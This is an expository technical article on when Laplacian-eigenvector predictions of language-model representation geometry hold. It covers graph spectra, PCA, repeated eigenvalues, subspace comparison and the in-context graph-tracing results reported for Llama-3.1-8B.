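# Where Laplacian-Eigenvector Predictions of Neural Representation Geometry Break Down

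## What does the spectral account of neural representations predict?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. We can treat each vector as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and ask how the points for related words lie relative to each other.

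Language models' vectors for related concepts often lie in recognisable shapes. The twelve months form a circle, the years of history form a smooth curve, and a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) collect these findings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They note that the same shapes appear across a range of architectures and tasks, and that the field has lacked a principle to explain why.

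The spectral account, one candidate explanation of representation geometry, starts with a graph in which edges connect neighbouring concepts, such as January and February or two adjoining squares of a board. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix are patterns that range from very smooth to very jagged. According to the account, the geometry of a network's representation vectors matches the smoothest of these patterns. If this held in general, a researcher could predict a shape inside a network from only a list of which concepts are neighbours.

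### The Laplacian and its smooth patterns

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and each edge may carry a positive weight that measures the strength of the link. For a graph with n nodes, the n-by-n table A lists the weight of the edge between nodes i and j in row i and column j, or zero if no edge joins them. A second table, D, has the total edge weight at each node along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. The lecture notes *Laplacian Matrix for Dimensionality Reduction and Clustering* (Wiskott and Schönfeld, 2019) give the example of a chain of three nodes with edge weights 0.2 and 0.8, whose Laplacian has the rows (0.2, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, 1.0, −0.8) and (0, −0.8, 0.8). Every row sums to zero, as in any Laplacian.

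If x assigns a number to each node, multiplying x by L gives each node the weighted sum of the differences between its value and its neighbours' values. Wiskott and Schönfeld explain this with heat flowing along the edges. If the numbers are temperatures, Lx is the rate at which each node cools. A node hotter than its neighbours loses heat, and a node at the same temperature as all its neighbours stays at that temperature.

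An eigenvector of L is an assignment x that L only rescales, so that Lx = λx, where λ is its eigenvalue. Under heat flow, an eigenvector keeps its shape and is multiplied by exp(−λt) after time t. The constant assignment, with one temperature everywhere, has eigenvalue 0 and never fades. Patterns with small eigenvalues fade slowly because linked nodes have nearly equal temperatures, while patterns with large eigenvalues, in which linked nodes differ sharply, fade fastest. If a graph has several unconnected pieces, each piece keeps its own temperature forever, and L has one zero eigenvalue per piece.

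Dirichlet energy measures smoothness as the sum, over all edges, of the edge weight times the squared difference between the values at the two linked nodes. If each node carries a vector, the squared distance between the two vectors replaces the squared difference. If each node carries a single number, the energy equals xᵀLx, which for an eigenvector of length one is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors therefore solve a sequence of minimisation problems. The first is the constant pattern, which has the lowest energy, zero. Each later one is the smoothest pattern of length one at right angles to all the earlier ones.

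The spectral embedding uses these patterns as coordinates. It skips the constant eigenvector and takes the ones with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, whose values at a node give that node's position. Two eigenvectors give a drawing in the plane, which for many graphs keeps neighbours close together and preserves the overall layout.

### A ring of six nodes

In a ring of six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, with every edge of weight 1, L replaces the value at each node with twice that value minus the values of its two neighbours. If the value at node j is cos(jθ), the neighbours' values sum to 2cos(θ)·cos(jθ), so L multiplies the whole pattern by 2 − 2cos(θ). The same holds for sines. The pattern has to repeat after six steps, so θ must be a multiple of 60 degrees. The distinct cases are 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees, which give the eigenvalues 0, 1, 3 and 4. At 60 and 120 degrees the sine and the cosine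 are two separate patterns, so the eigenvalues 1 and 3 each occur twice.

| Eigenvalue | Values at nodes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 |
| 3 | 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The eigenvalues can be checked at node 0. In the first pattern with eigenvalue 1, node 0 has the value 1 and both its neighbours have 0.5, so the Laplacian gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is 1 times the value at node 0. In the last row, node 0 again has the value 1 but both neighbours have −1, so the Laplacian gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is 4 times the value at node 0.

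The two patterns with eigenvalue 1 give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a drawing. They place node 0 at (1, 0), node 1 at (0.5, 0.87), node 2 at (−0.5, 0.87), and so on around a regular hexagon in ring order. Any rotated copy of this hexagon is an equally valid spectral embedding, because the two patterns share an eigenvalue. The patterns with eigenvalue 3 make a much worse drawing. They put opposite nodes, such as 0 and 3, on the same point, so the six nodes collapse onto the three corners of a triangle. Each of the ring's six edges has length 1 in the hexagon, for a total energy of 6, and length √3 in the triangle, for a total energy of 18.

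Published papers do not all define energy the same way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (*In-Context Learning of Representations*), sum over ordered pairs of nodes, so they count each edge twice and their energy is 2xᵀLx. By this definition the hexagon has energy 12. In the appendix where they prove their main theorem, they omit the factor of two and set the energy equal to xᵀLx. The omission does not affect the proof, since doubling every energy does not change which is smallest, but anyone comparing an energy from their definition with an eigenvalue has to halve it first.

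### A language model on a hidden graph

The best-known test of the spectral account in a large language model is Park and colleagues' experiment on in-context graph tracing. They took common words with no obvious relation to each other, such as apple, bird, sand and math, and placed them at random on the nodes of a graph. A random walk on the graph then produced a long sequence of neighbouring words. They gave this sequence to Llama-3.1-8B without further training and never showed it the graph. To do well, the model has to give high probability to words that neighbour the latest one. The graphs were a square grid of 16 nodes, a ring of 10 and a honeycomb lattice of 30. For the ring, they drew random pairs of neighbours instead of using a continuous walk.

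At each point in the text, they averaged the model's vectors for each word at a given layer over the last 50 tokens. To make sure that every word occurred, they ran prompts in parallel, one starting from each node of the graph.

That leaves 16 points for the grid in 4,096 dimensions, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the dimensions to a few. It first subtracts the average of all the points, which centers them on the origin. It then finds the direction along which the points spread most, the first principal component (PC), then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points' coordinates along the first two PCs preserves as much of the spread as any two-dimensional plot can. The coordinates along one PC form a list of 16 numbers, one per word. An eigenvector of the grid's Laplacian is also a list of 16 numbers,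 one per node, and the spectral account is a claim about how these lists compare.

With 200 words of context, the picture shows little order. As the context grows to 1,400 words, the mean vectors after layer 26 (of 32) settle into a grid that mirrors the hidden one, though somewhat wide in the middle and pinched at the edges. The ring also appears. Early layers still reflect the words' ordinary meanings, with apple and orange close together at layer 6. By about layer 26 they are nearly opposite each other on the ring, as in the hidden graph. Words that already have a strong structure, such as the days of the week, are harder to move, and their new ring appears only in the third and fourth PCs.

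Park and colleagues also tracked the Dirichlet energy of the mean vectors on the true graph and the model's rule-following accuracy, which is the total probability it gives to valid neighbours of the current word. As the context grows from one token to about a thousand, the energy falls, and soon after it reaches its minimum, the accuracy starts to climb steeply. They found the same order in four other models, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family, on all three graphs. We would expect this order if the geometry supported the predictions, but it would also appear if seeing more of the walk improved the geometry and the predictions separately.

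The energy would also fall if every word's vector became the same, in which case it would reach zero and the geometry would be empty. Park and colleagues had to rule this out. The distinct points in their plots are evidence against it, and the energy never reaches zero. They also recomputed the energy after centring the vectors and dividing by their variance, which makes the empty solution impossible. The curves keep their general form but become noisier and change less. In the published plots for the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, the original energy ranges from roughly 0.02 to 0.10, and the standardised energy only from about 0.205 to 0.235. Some loss of contrast is expected, because standardising gives every dimension equal weight, including those unrelated to the graph. Still, the raw curves make the reorganisation look larger than the standardised ones do.

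Copying is the obvious alternative explanation for the model's accuracy. A model that found an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeated the word next to it would score 1 for any word already seen and 0 for any other. On a 50-node graph, the paper's simplified sampling formula gives such a model an accuracy of about 0.64 after 50 draws. Neither this curve nor a stricter version that requires two earlier sightings fits Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a 50-node ring or a 25-node grid. That accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster after a fairly sharp turning point. The context length at the turning point grows as a power law in the size of the graph. On the hexagonal lattices, the model does worse than the copying baseline, which the paper interprets as a hint of a different process. The poor fits exclude copying with these thresholds, but not every form of copying.

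The most direct evidence for the spectral account comes from Park and colleagues, who computed the cosine between the word coordinates along each of the first two PCs and the matching Laplacian eigenvector, ignoring sign, so that 1 is a perfect match. They got 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and 0.745 and 0.755 for the hexagonal lattice. Two unrelated patterns over 16 nodes would typically score around 0.2, so all of these are far from chance. But the square of a cosine measures how much of one pattern lies along the other, and 0.75 squared is 0.56, so almost half of each hexagonal PC lies outside the predicted eigenvector. Park and colleagues also took the ring figures from layer 10, because the ring is visible there, but used the last layer for the other two graphs.

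### From low energy to the spectral embedding

Many arrangements keep neighbours fairly close, and it is not obvious why a low-energy one should have Laplacian eigenvectors as its PCs. Park and colleagues propose that the model in effect minimises an energy as the context grows, and they prove a theorem that connects such a minimum to these PCs.

The mean vectors form a table H with one row per node and one column per dimension. Its singular value decomposition is H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are unit-length patterns over the nodes, all at right angles to one another. Σ holds the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the size of each pattern, and V assigns each pattern its own direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. Minimising the energy alone would shrink everything to a point, so the theorem requires the singular values to stay above fixed floors, ε₁ > ε₂ > … > ε_s > 0. The table with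 the least Dirichlet energy under these floors has the spectral embedding as its leading PCs, so the node coordinates along PC k follow eigenvector k + 1, counting the constant pattern as eigenvector 1.

The proof has three steps. First, put the decomposition into the energy. V drops out, because rotating the whole space changes no distances, and the energy becomes a sum, over all patterns, of σₖ² times the energy of the pattern uₖ. Since no pattern has negative energy, nothing is gained by making a singular value larger than it has to be, and each one sits at its floor. (The constant pattern costs nothing at any size, so its singular value could be larger, but PCA is about to discard it.)

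The sum to be minimised multiplies each pattern's energy by the square of its singular value, so it is smallest when the largest singular value goes with the smoothest pattern, the second largest with the next smoothest, and so on. For example, with singular values 3 and 1 and two patterns of energy 1 and 3, this pairing gives 9·1 + 1·3 = 12, while the reverse gives 9·3 + 1·1 = 28. To rule out choices that mix the patterns, Park and colleagues use a 1949 theorem of Ky Fan, which states that for any number m, no m patterns at right angles to each other can have a smaller total energy than the m Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The weighted sum can be rewritten as a combination of such totals with positive weights, and the eigenvectors minimise all the totals at once, so they also minimise the weighted sum.

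Last, PCA subtracts the mean. This removes the constant pattern, which the pairing gave the largest singular value, and the remaining eigenvectors move up one place, so s floors yield s − 1 informative PCs. The paper's formal statement allows one more, but this doesn't affect the claim about the first two PCs, which needs only three floors and is the one that matters for a two-dimensional plot.

The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. It takes the floors on the singular values as given and doesn't explain why a trained network would hold those values at fixed and distinct levels. The floors also set the scale of each axis, so the theorem determines which pattern lies along each PC but not how far the points spread along it. A square grid stretched into a long rectangle satisfies it equally well. The theorem also describes the exact minimum of the energy, whereas in the experiments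 the energy falls and then stays above zero. A set of vectors can have fairly low energy while a good part of its spread follows some other pattern, as the hexagonal lattice seems to show. The cosines are therefore better evidence for the account than the energy curves, even though the energy curves prompted the theory.

Park and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics explains why the grid appears only after a certain amount of context. Early in the walk, the text has revealed only disconnected fragments of the graph. A graph in several fragments has several zero-energy patterns, each constant within every fragment. These would fill the leading PCs with information about which fragment a word belongs to, but not about the layout inside it. Once the fragments join, only one constant pattern remains and the layout can appear in the leading PCs. The researchers compare this to percolation,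 the sudden appearance of one large connected cluster as links accumulate in a network, but call the analogy loose because their graphs are small. They estimate that a proper test would need graph sizes that differ by at least a factor of 100.

### Where researchers apply the account, and what it claims

The spectral account covers three settings. The first is in-context graph tracing, where a trained model is given a new graph in its prompt. In the second, a model memorises a graph's edges in its weights during training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that the node vectors of small Transformers reflect the layout of the entire graph, and they identify the simplest form of this storage with Laplacian eigenvectors. The third setting is ordinary text, where Karkada and colleagues derive the circle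 of months from how often pairs of months occur near each other, which depends mainly on the time between them.

In each setting, three claims of very different strength are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the leading PCs of a set of vectors resemble the leading Laplacian eigenvectors of a stated graph. We can check this by measurement alone, as we did with the cosines above.

A stronger claim is that the graph caused the geometry, through a spectral mechanism that produces these eigenvectors because of how the nodes are linked. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) repeats the energy measurement with a correction for how many neighbours each node has. It already takes this step when it treats low energy as a sign that the model has internalised the graph's adjacency beyond what token co-occurrence alone would produce. Low energy is not enough to show this. Repeated averaging between neighbours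 also leaves smooth patterns, as the heat example suggests, and ordinary attention heads that copy from earlier context might do such averaging. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) reject energy minimisation as the fundamental cause. In their analysis, the energy falls as a by-product of attention layers repeatedly mixing the vectors of related tokens.

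The strongest claim is that the model uses the geometry, so that its answers depend on where a word sits in the grid or ring. A shape can be visible in the vectors without affecting the output. Park and colleagues changed a word's coordinates along the first few PCs to those of another word, and found that the model's predictions often changed to match. They describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that graph-shaped representations do form as the context grows, but that models often cannot use them flexibly.

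## What counts as a match when Laplacian eigenvalues repeat?

Park and colleagues scored their representations by comparing PC 1 with one Laplacian eigenvector and PC 2 with the next. This works well if each eigenvector is unique up to sign and scale. On symmetric graphs such as rings and grids, many eigenvalues repeat, so their eigenvectors are not unique and a perfect representation can get a poor score.

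The smallest freedom in choosing an eigenvector is its sign. If Lx = λx, then −x satisfies the same equation, and the graph gives no reason to prefer either. PCA has the same ambiguity, so Park and colleagues took the absolute value of each cosine, which loses almost no information.

When two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, there is more freedom in choosing them. If x and y both have eigenvalue λ, then any mixture ax + by has eigenvalue λ too. This is why the hexagon of the six-node ring could be rotated freely. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*. If the columns of V are unit eigenvectors at right angles to each other, all with the same eigenvalue, then the columns of VQ are also such a set for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning any rotation, with or without a mirror flip. Sign freedom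 is the case with one column, where Q can only be 1 or −1. They wanted neural networks that take eigenvectors as input and give the same answer whichever basis a numerical solver returns. In ZINC, a standard chemistry dataset, 64% of the molecule graphs have at least one repeated eigenvalue.

Repeated eigenvalues usually come from symmetry in the graph. Suppose we can relabel the nodes so that every edge lands on an edge of the same weight. Applying the relabelling to an eigenvector gives a pattern with the same eigenvalue, because the graph has not changed. Unless the new pattern is the old one or its negative, the two are independent and the eigenvalue repeats. For example, turning the six-node ring by one step changes the pattern 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 into 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, so the eigenvalue 1 repeats. A simple chain of nodes has only a mirror symmetry, which maps each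 eigenvector to itself or its negative, and all the eigenvalues of a chain are different.

### The spectrum of the 4×4 grid

Park and colleagues' 16-node grid is a product of two chains of four nodes, one for rows and one for columns. A chain of four has these eigenvectors (the names are only labels):

- flat, with eigenvalue 0 and values 1, 1, 1, 1
- slope, with eigenvalue 0.586 and values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92
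- bend, with eigenvalue 2 and values 1, −1, −1, 1
- zigzag, with eigenvalue 3.414 and values 0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38

Multiplying a row pattern by a column pattern at each node gives an eigenvector of the grid. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the two chain eigenvalues, because the grid's Laplacian adds the differences along rows to the differences along columns. The sixteen possible pairs of patterns give the whole spectrum.

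| Eigenvalue | Patterns that produce it | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | flat × flat | 1 |
| 0.586 | flat × slope, slope × flat | 2 |
| 1.172 | slope × slope | 1 |
| 2 | flat × bend, bend × flat | 2 |
| 2.586 | slope × bend, bend × slope | 2 |
| 3.414 | flat × zigzag, zigzag × flat | 2 |
| 4 | slope × zigzag, zigzag × slope, bend × bend | 3 |
| 5.414 | bend × zigzag, zigzag × bend | 2 |
| 6.828 | zigzag × zigzag | 1 |

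The pairs come from exchanging rows and columns, which leaves the grid unchanged and turns flat × slope into slope × flat. The exchange maps bend × bend to itself, so it doesn't explain why that pattern shares the eigenvalue 4 with slope × zigzag and zigzag × slope. They match only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 0.586 + 3.414. If the middle edge of every row and column has a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, the grid keeps all its symmetries, but the slope–zigzag pair moves together to 4.2 while bend × bend stays at 4. A small change in the edge weights can therefore remove an accidental repeat while leaving the pairs intact.

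Only the two patterns at 0.586 matter for a two-dimensional plot. One slopes across the columns and the other slopes down the rows. A pattern that slopes from one corner to the opposite corner has exactly the same energy, even though the row and column directions look like the grid's natural axes.

In *Laplacian Canonization*, Ma, Wang and Wang (2023) asked when a rule can pick one basis without depending on how we number the nodes. They proved that no such rule exists if some renumbering changes the basis vectors but preserves the space they span. A mirror flip of the grid does this to the pair of eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.586. Even a single eigenvector can fail. On a two-node graph, swapping the nodes turns (1, −1) into its own negative, so no such rule can fix the sign. On three molecular datasets, their algorithm found a canonical choice for more than 90% of eigenvectors. Most molecules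 are irregular enough for this to work, but rings and square grids, which interpretability researchers like because they are easy to recognise in a plot, are close to the worst case.

### A perfect match that scores 0.71

Suppose a model's mean vectors for the 16 words reproduce the spectral embedding exactly, but the PCs come out along the diagonals of the grid instead of along its rows and columns. If r and c are the two slope patterns, each of length one, the PCs are (r + c)/√2 and (r − c)/√2. The absolute cosine between either PC and either slope pattern is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so when each PC is compared with a single eigenvector, half of its squared length seems to lie outside the predicted pattern. But the two PCs span the same plane as r and c, and the plot shows the same grid standing on one corner.

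Park and colleagues' cosines for the grid and the ring were all 0.93 or higher. Both graphs have a repeated eigenvalue here, and the appendix that reports the cosines gives no rule for choosing the basis. The cosines are still informative, because a poor choice of basis can hide overlap between the planes but cannot create it. The mean of the two squared cosines is a lower bound on the overlap, about 0.91 for the grid and 0.88 for the ring.

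The hexagonal lattice, where both cosines were about 0.75, is harder to interpret. Part of each PC may lie outside the predicted plane, but two PCs that lie in the plane and are rotated within it by about 41 degrees would give the same cosines. A patch of 30 honeycomb nodes need not have an exactly repeated eigenvalue for the PCs to rotate this way, since two close eigenvalues are enough. The cosines of PC 1 with the second eigenvector and of PC 2 with the first would distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report them.

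Park and colleagues attribute the plotted grid's wide middle and narrow edges to the random walk, which visits the inner four nodes more often. But the slope pattern has a gap of 0.54 between each outer value and its neighbor and 0.77 between the two middle values, so the spectral embedding is wider in the middle even without any difference in visits. The cosine is not sensitive to such details. Four evenly spaced coordinates have a cosine of 0.997 with the slope pattern, so an evenly spaced grid would also pass as a spectral embedding by this measure.

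### Eigenvalues that are nearly equal

Exact repeats need exact symmetry, which real data rarely have. But close eigenvalues cause a similar problem, because measurement noise mixes their eigenvectors. Suppose two eigenvalues differ by g, and an error adds a term b that links their eigenvectors. This rotates the eigenvectors by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2b/g. With b = 0.025, the rotation is about 1.4 degrees when g = 1 and 22.5 degrees when g = 0.05.

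The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to matrices of any size. In the variant that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved, the only gap that matters is the one in the true, error-free matrix. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) writes it out for the space spanned by the first d eigenvectors:

sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1})

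Here Σ is the true matrix, Σ̂ is the measured one, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the size of the error (the most by which it can stretch a unit vector), and Θ is the largest angle between the true space and the measured one. The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue included and the first one left out, so gaps inside the group don't affect the bound. For the 4×4 grid, the three smoothest patterns are the constant one and the two slopes, and the gap to the next eigenvalue is 1.172 − 0.586 = 0.586. The same bound applies when we count eigenvalues from the small end, so an error of size 0.05 in the Laplacian can turn the space spanned by these three patterns by at most about 10 degrees, though it can turn the two slopes by any angle within their plane.

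PCA of the representation has the same weakness, with the variances along the PCs as the eigenvalues. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) repeatedly sampled points from a two-dimensional distribution with equal variance in every direction, and the PCs of the samples pointed in all directions. Measured variances are almost never exactly equal, so PCA returns specific axes even when the underlying distribution has no preferred ones. Using a criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters, Szwagier and Pennec conclude that with 1,000 samples we should treat two neighbouring variances as equal if they differ by less than 21% of the larger one. An older rule from climate research gives 8.6%. Szwagier and Pennec's formula gives about 70% for 16 samples, but 16 words on a grid are not independent draws from a normal distribution, so this is only a rough guide to how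 much two variances must differ before we can distinguish them with so few points.

One of their experiments resembles the grid case. They generated 500 random images on a 64×64 square by summing the nine smoothest Laplacian patterns with random weights, giving smoother patterns more variance, and then adding noise. The expected eigenvalue multiplicities were 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the first five match those of the 4×4 grid. PCA returned mixtures of the true patterns, most visibly in components 5 and 6 and in components 7 and 8. Rotating the components within each group to make them simpler by an outside criterion recovered the original patterns more clearly.

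### Comparing whole subspaces

The plane is stable but the axes inside it are not, so we should compare planes. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original Davis–Kahan theorem concerns subspaces to avoid trouble with repeated eigenvalues. The standard way to compare subspaces is by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces. If the columns of the matrices U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. In the diamond example, every entry of UᵀV is 0.71 or −0.71, but both singular values are 1, so both angles are zero.

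The projection matrix VVᵀ represents the subspace as a table over pairs of nodes. For the hexagon, the table has 1/3 on the diagonal, 1/6 for neighbours, −1/6 for nodes two steps apart and −1/3 for opposite nodes, and every rotated copy of the hexagon gives the same table. Lim and colleagues use this matrix because it discards only the choice of basis. The average squared cosine of the principal angles is a convenient single score. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by the number of dimensions k. Nava and Wyart (2026) call it top-k eigenspace alignment in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

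A subspace score ignores how the variance is distributed inside the subspace, so a hexagon squashed almost to a line still gets a perfect score. The score also depends on the choice of k, and if k splits a group of equal eigenvalues, the result again depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. After the constant pattern, the grid's groups have sizes 2, 1, 2, 2, and so on. If k = 4, the comparison includes the first three patterns and one arbitrary member of the pair with eigenvalue 2. A representation that matches the spectral embedding perfectly could then score anywhere from 0.75 to 1. Nava and Wyart sum their score over every k from 1 to 15, including values that split groups, so part of the total depends on arbitrary choices of basis.

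They also justify comparing subspaces with a Davis–Kahan bound that lacks Yu and colleagues' factor of two. Without that factor the bound is slightly too strong, though their reason for comparing subspaces still holds. An error just under half the gap can turn an eigenvector by almost 45 degrees, which has a sine of 0.71, but their inequality allows a sine of at most 0.5.

Comparing Gram matrices avoids having to choose k and preserves how far the points spread in each direction. A Gram matrix contains the inner products between the words' vectors, so rotating the whole representation space leaves it unchanged. But to predict one, we must specify how much variance each Laplacian pattern has, and Park and colleagues' theorem takes those amounts as given. Unrelated features with large variance also contribute fully to the Gram matrix, whereas a subspace comparison can exclude them if they lie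 in other dimensions.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* uses two measures on a 5×5 grid that need no eigenvectors and so don't depend on a choice of basis. They are the Dirichlet energy and a distance correlation, which rises as the distances between word vectors come to follow the layout of the grid. However, neither measure is specific to the spectral account, since an evenly spaced grid also keeps neighbours close and distant nodes far apart.

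Any overlap score also needs a chance level, which depends on how many dimensions we compare. Once we subtract the mean, patterns over 16 nodes lie in a 15-dimensional space. A random unit vector has, on average, 1/15 of its squared length along any one direction, and so 2/15 in any fixed plane. The expected mean squared cosine between a random plane and the predicted one is therefore 2/15, or about 0.13, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.37. For k dimensions the chance level is k/15, which is a third for five dimensions, two thirds for ten and 1 for all fifteen. A score of 0.7 is far above chance in two dimensions but barely above it in ten. Smaller graphs also have higher chance levels. In two dimensions, the level is 2/9, or 0.22, for Park and colleagues' ring of 10 nodes and 2/29, or 0.07, for the 30-node hexagonal lattice. The overlaps implied by their cosines, at least 0.91,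 0.88 and 0.56, are all well above chance.

Nava and Wyart also use k/15 as a baseline, since their trees have 15 words, and add a second baseline that shuffles which vector belongs to which word. The shuffled baseline is the better control at small k. The leading eigenvector in their theory is positive at every word and stays positive after a shuffle, so it overlaps strongly with the prediction for a reason unrelated to the tree. A random direction would overlap by only 1/15.

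### Directions that the graph leaves open

Comparing subspaces corrects an unfair score, but it also weakens the prediction, which no longer covers individual PCs. Suppose a model's ring is an ellipse, with clearly more variance along one axis than the other. The PCs are then well defined, and we could find them again in a new sample. But the ring graph doesn't predict which word the long axis passes through, because rotating the ring by one step moves the axis to the next word and leaves the graph unchanged.

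The energy theorem has the same gap. With singular values of 3 and 1 on the two slopes of the 4×4 grid, the energy is 9 × 0.586 + 1 × 0.586 = 5.86, and it is the same if those singular values are on the two diagonal patterns instead. Minimising the energy therefore determines the plane but not the axes within it. The theorem also requires strictly unequal singular values, so on a ring it describes an ellipse with undetermined axes and excludes the perfect circle, which is the most natural outcome when every node has the same role. Without that requirement we would still get the plane, but we could not claim that each PC is an eigenvector.

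When a model stretches such a pair unequally, the cause must be something other than the symmetric graph. It could be the words' ordinary meanings, uneven visits in a particular random walk, or noise. Placing the same words on the ring in a new random order can help tell these apart. If the stretched axis follows the words, that suggests their meanings are the cause. If the axis changes from walk to walk while the order stays fixed, that suggests sampling is the cause.

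Trees also have repeated eigenvalues, which are easier to misread there. Nava and Wyart study sets of words from WordNet, a database that links English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". In one of their examples, organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. They predict the geometry from a co-occurrence matrix whose entries fall with distance on the tree, but the splits that share an eigenvalue in that matrix also share one in the tree's Laplacian. The pattern with 1 at flower, −1 at tree and 0 everywhere else is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 1, because the Laplacian gives 1 − 0 = 1 at flower and the two children cancel at plant. The pattern with 1 at bird and −1 at fish also has eigenvalue 1. The only smaller nonzero eigenvalue is 0.27, for the pattern that separates plants from animals.

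Any mixture of the two finer splits is therefore equally valid. One such mixture puts flower and bird on one side and tree and fish on the other. The tree's symmetry is enough to produce a PC like this, so finding one in a model need not reflect a property that flowers share with birds. Nava and Wyart expect these mixtures, and they pick one direction from the shared plane to draw their figures. Noise in real word statistics separates the eigenvalues slightly, so PCA returns one particular mixture, which may differ in another corpus. On their larger trees, with 15 words, the four splits between pairs of leaves share one eigenvalue, so the arbitrary part of the geometry has four dimensions.

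In this binary tree, each split belongs to its own branch, so we could decide to prefer the directions that involve only one branch. This doesn't work when a concept has three or more children. If animal divided into dog, cat and horse, with equal links, two independent contrasts would separate them. We could take dog against cat and horse against the other two, or cat against horse and dog against the other two, or any rotation of either pair. The three vectors form an equilateral triangle, which has no preferred axes. In their extension to such trees, Nava and Wyart choose a basis for these contrasts, and the equations do not depend on which one they choose. Natural taxonomies have branches of different sizes and depths, so their eigenvalues nearly repeat instead of repeating exactly. The leading contrasts between siblings may then have preferred directions in principle, but the small gaps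 between their eigenvalues make those directions sensitive to noise.

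## Which graph, edge weights and Laplacian should the prediction use?

Comparing whole eigenspaces removes the arbitrary choice of axes, but the prediction still depends on which matrix the eigenspaces come from. Specifying "the Laplacian of the concept graph" leaves open which concepts are linked, how strong each link is, and whether to correct for nodes that have more links than others. Each of these choices can change the predicted geometry, and a researcher who makes them after looking at the vectors can fit any geometry.

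### Four matrices for one path

In a path of four nodes joined by three edges of weight 1, the end nodes have degree 1 and the middle nodes have degree 2, where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. At least four matrices could represent this graph in a spectral prediction, and each has an eigenvector that varies smoothly from the left end to the right. The table scales each of these eigenvectors so that its first entry is 1. In the table, I is the identity matrix.

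| Matrix | Formula | Slow left-to-right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized Laplacian | D − A | 1, 0.41, −0.41, −1 |
| Random-walk Laplacian | I − D⁻¹A | 1, 0.50, −0.50, −1 |
| Adjacency matrix | A | 1, 0.62, −0.62, −1 |
| Symmetric-normalized Laplacian | I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) | 1, 0.71, −0.71, −1 |

This pattern has the smallest nonzero eigenvalue for all three Laplacians. The order is reversed for the adjacency matrix, where smoother patterns have larger eigenvalues, and this pattern has the second-largest.

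The random-walk Laplacian uses averages where the unnormalized one uses sums. D⁻¹A contains the probabilities that a random walker steps from one node to another, so I − D⁻¹A subtracts the average of the neighbours' values from each node's value. In the table's second row, the first node's value is 1 and its only neighbour's is 0.5, which leaves 0.5. The second node's value is 0.5 and its neighbours average 0.25, which leaves 0.25. Both results are half the node's own value, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. The symmetric-normalized Laplacian divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. It has the same eigenvalues as the random-walk version, and its eigenvectors are the random-walk ones multiplied at each node by the square root of the degree, which changes 0.50 to 0.71.

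For the first three matrices in the table, the values of a middle node's neighbours add up to a fixed multiple of the node's own value. The matrices differ only at the ends, and the difference can be described by adding an imaginary node beyond each end so that the end nodes follow the same rule. Under the unnormalized Laplacian, this extra node has the same value as the end node. Under the random-walk Laplacian, it has the value of the end node's neighbour, and under the adjacency matrix, it is zero. On a long path, the two Laplacian patterns both approach half a wave with its extremes at the ends. The adjacency pattern approaches a full wave that returns to zero at both ends, and its cosine with the unnormalized pattern falls from 0.99 on four nodes to about 0.85.

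Which Laplacian's eigenvectors can match the PCs depends on how the PCA weights words. When every word counts once, as in Park and colleagues' analysis of one mean vector per word, the node patterns along different PCs are always orthogonal. Eigenvectors of the random-walk Laplacian are orthogonal only if each node is weighted by its degree, so in general they cannot all be PCs in that analysis. They would suit a PCA over all token positions, where words that the walk visits more often carry more weight.

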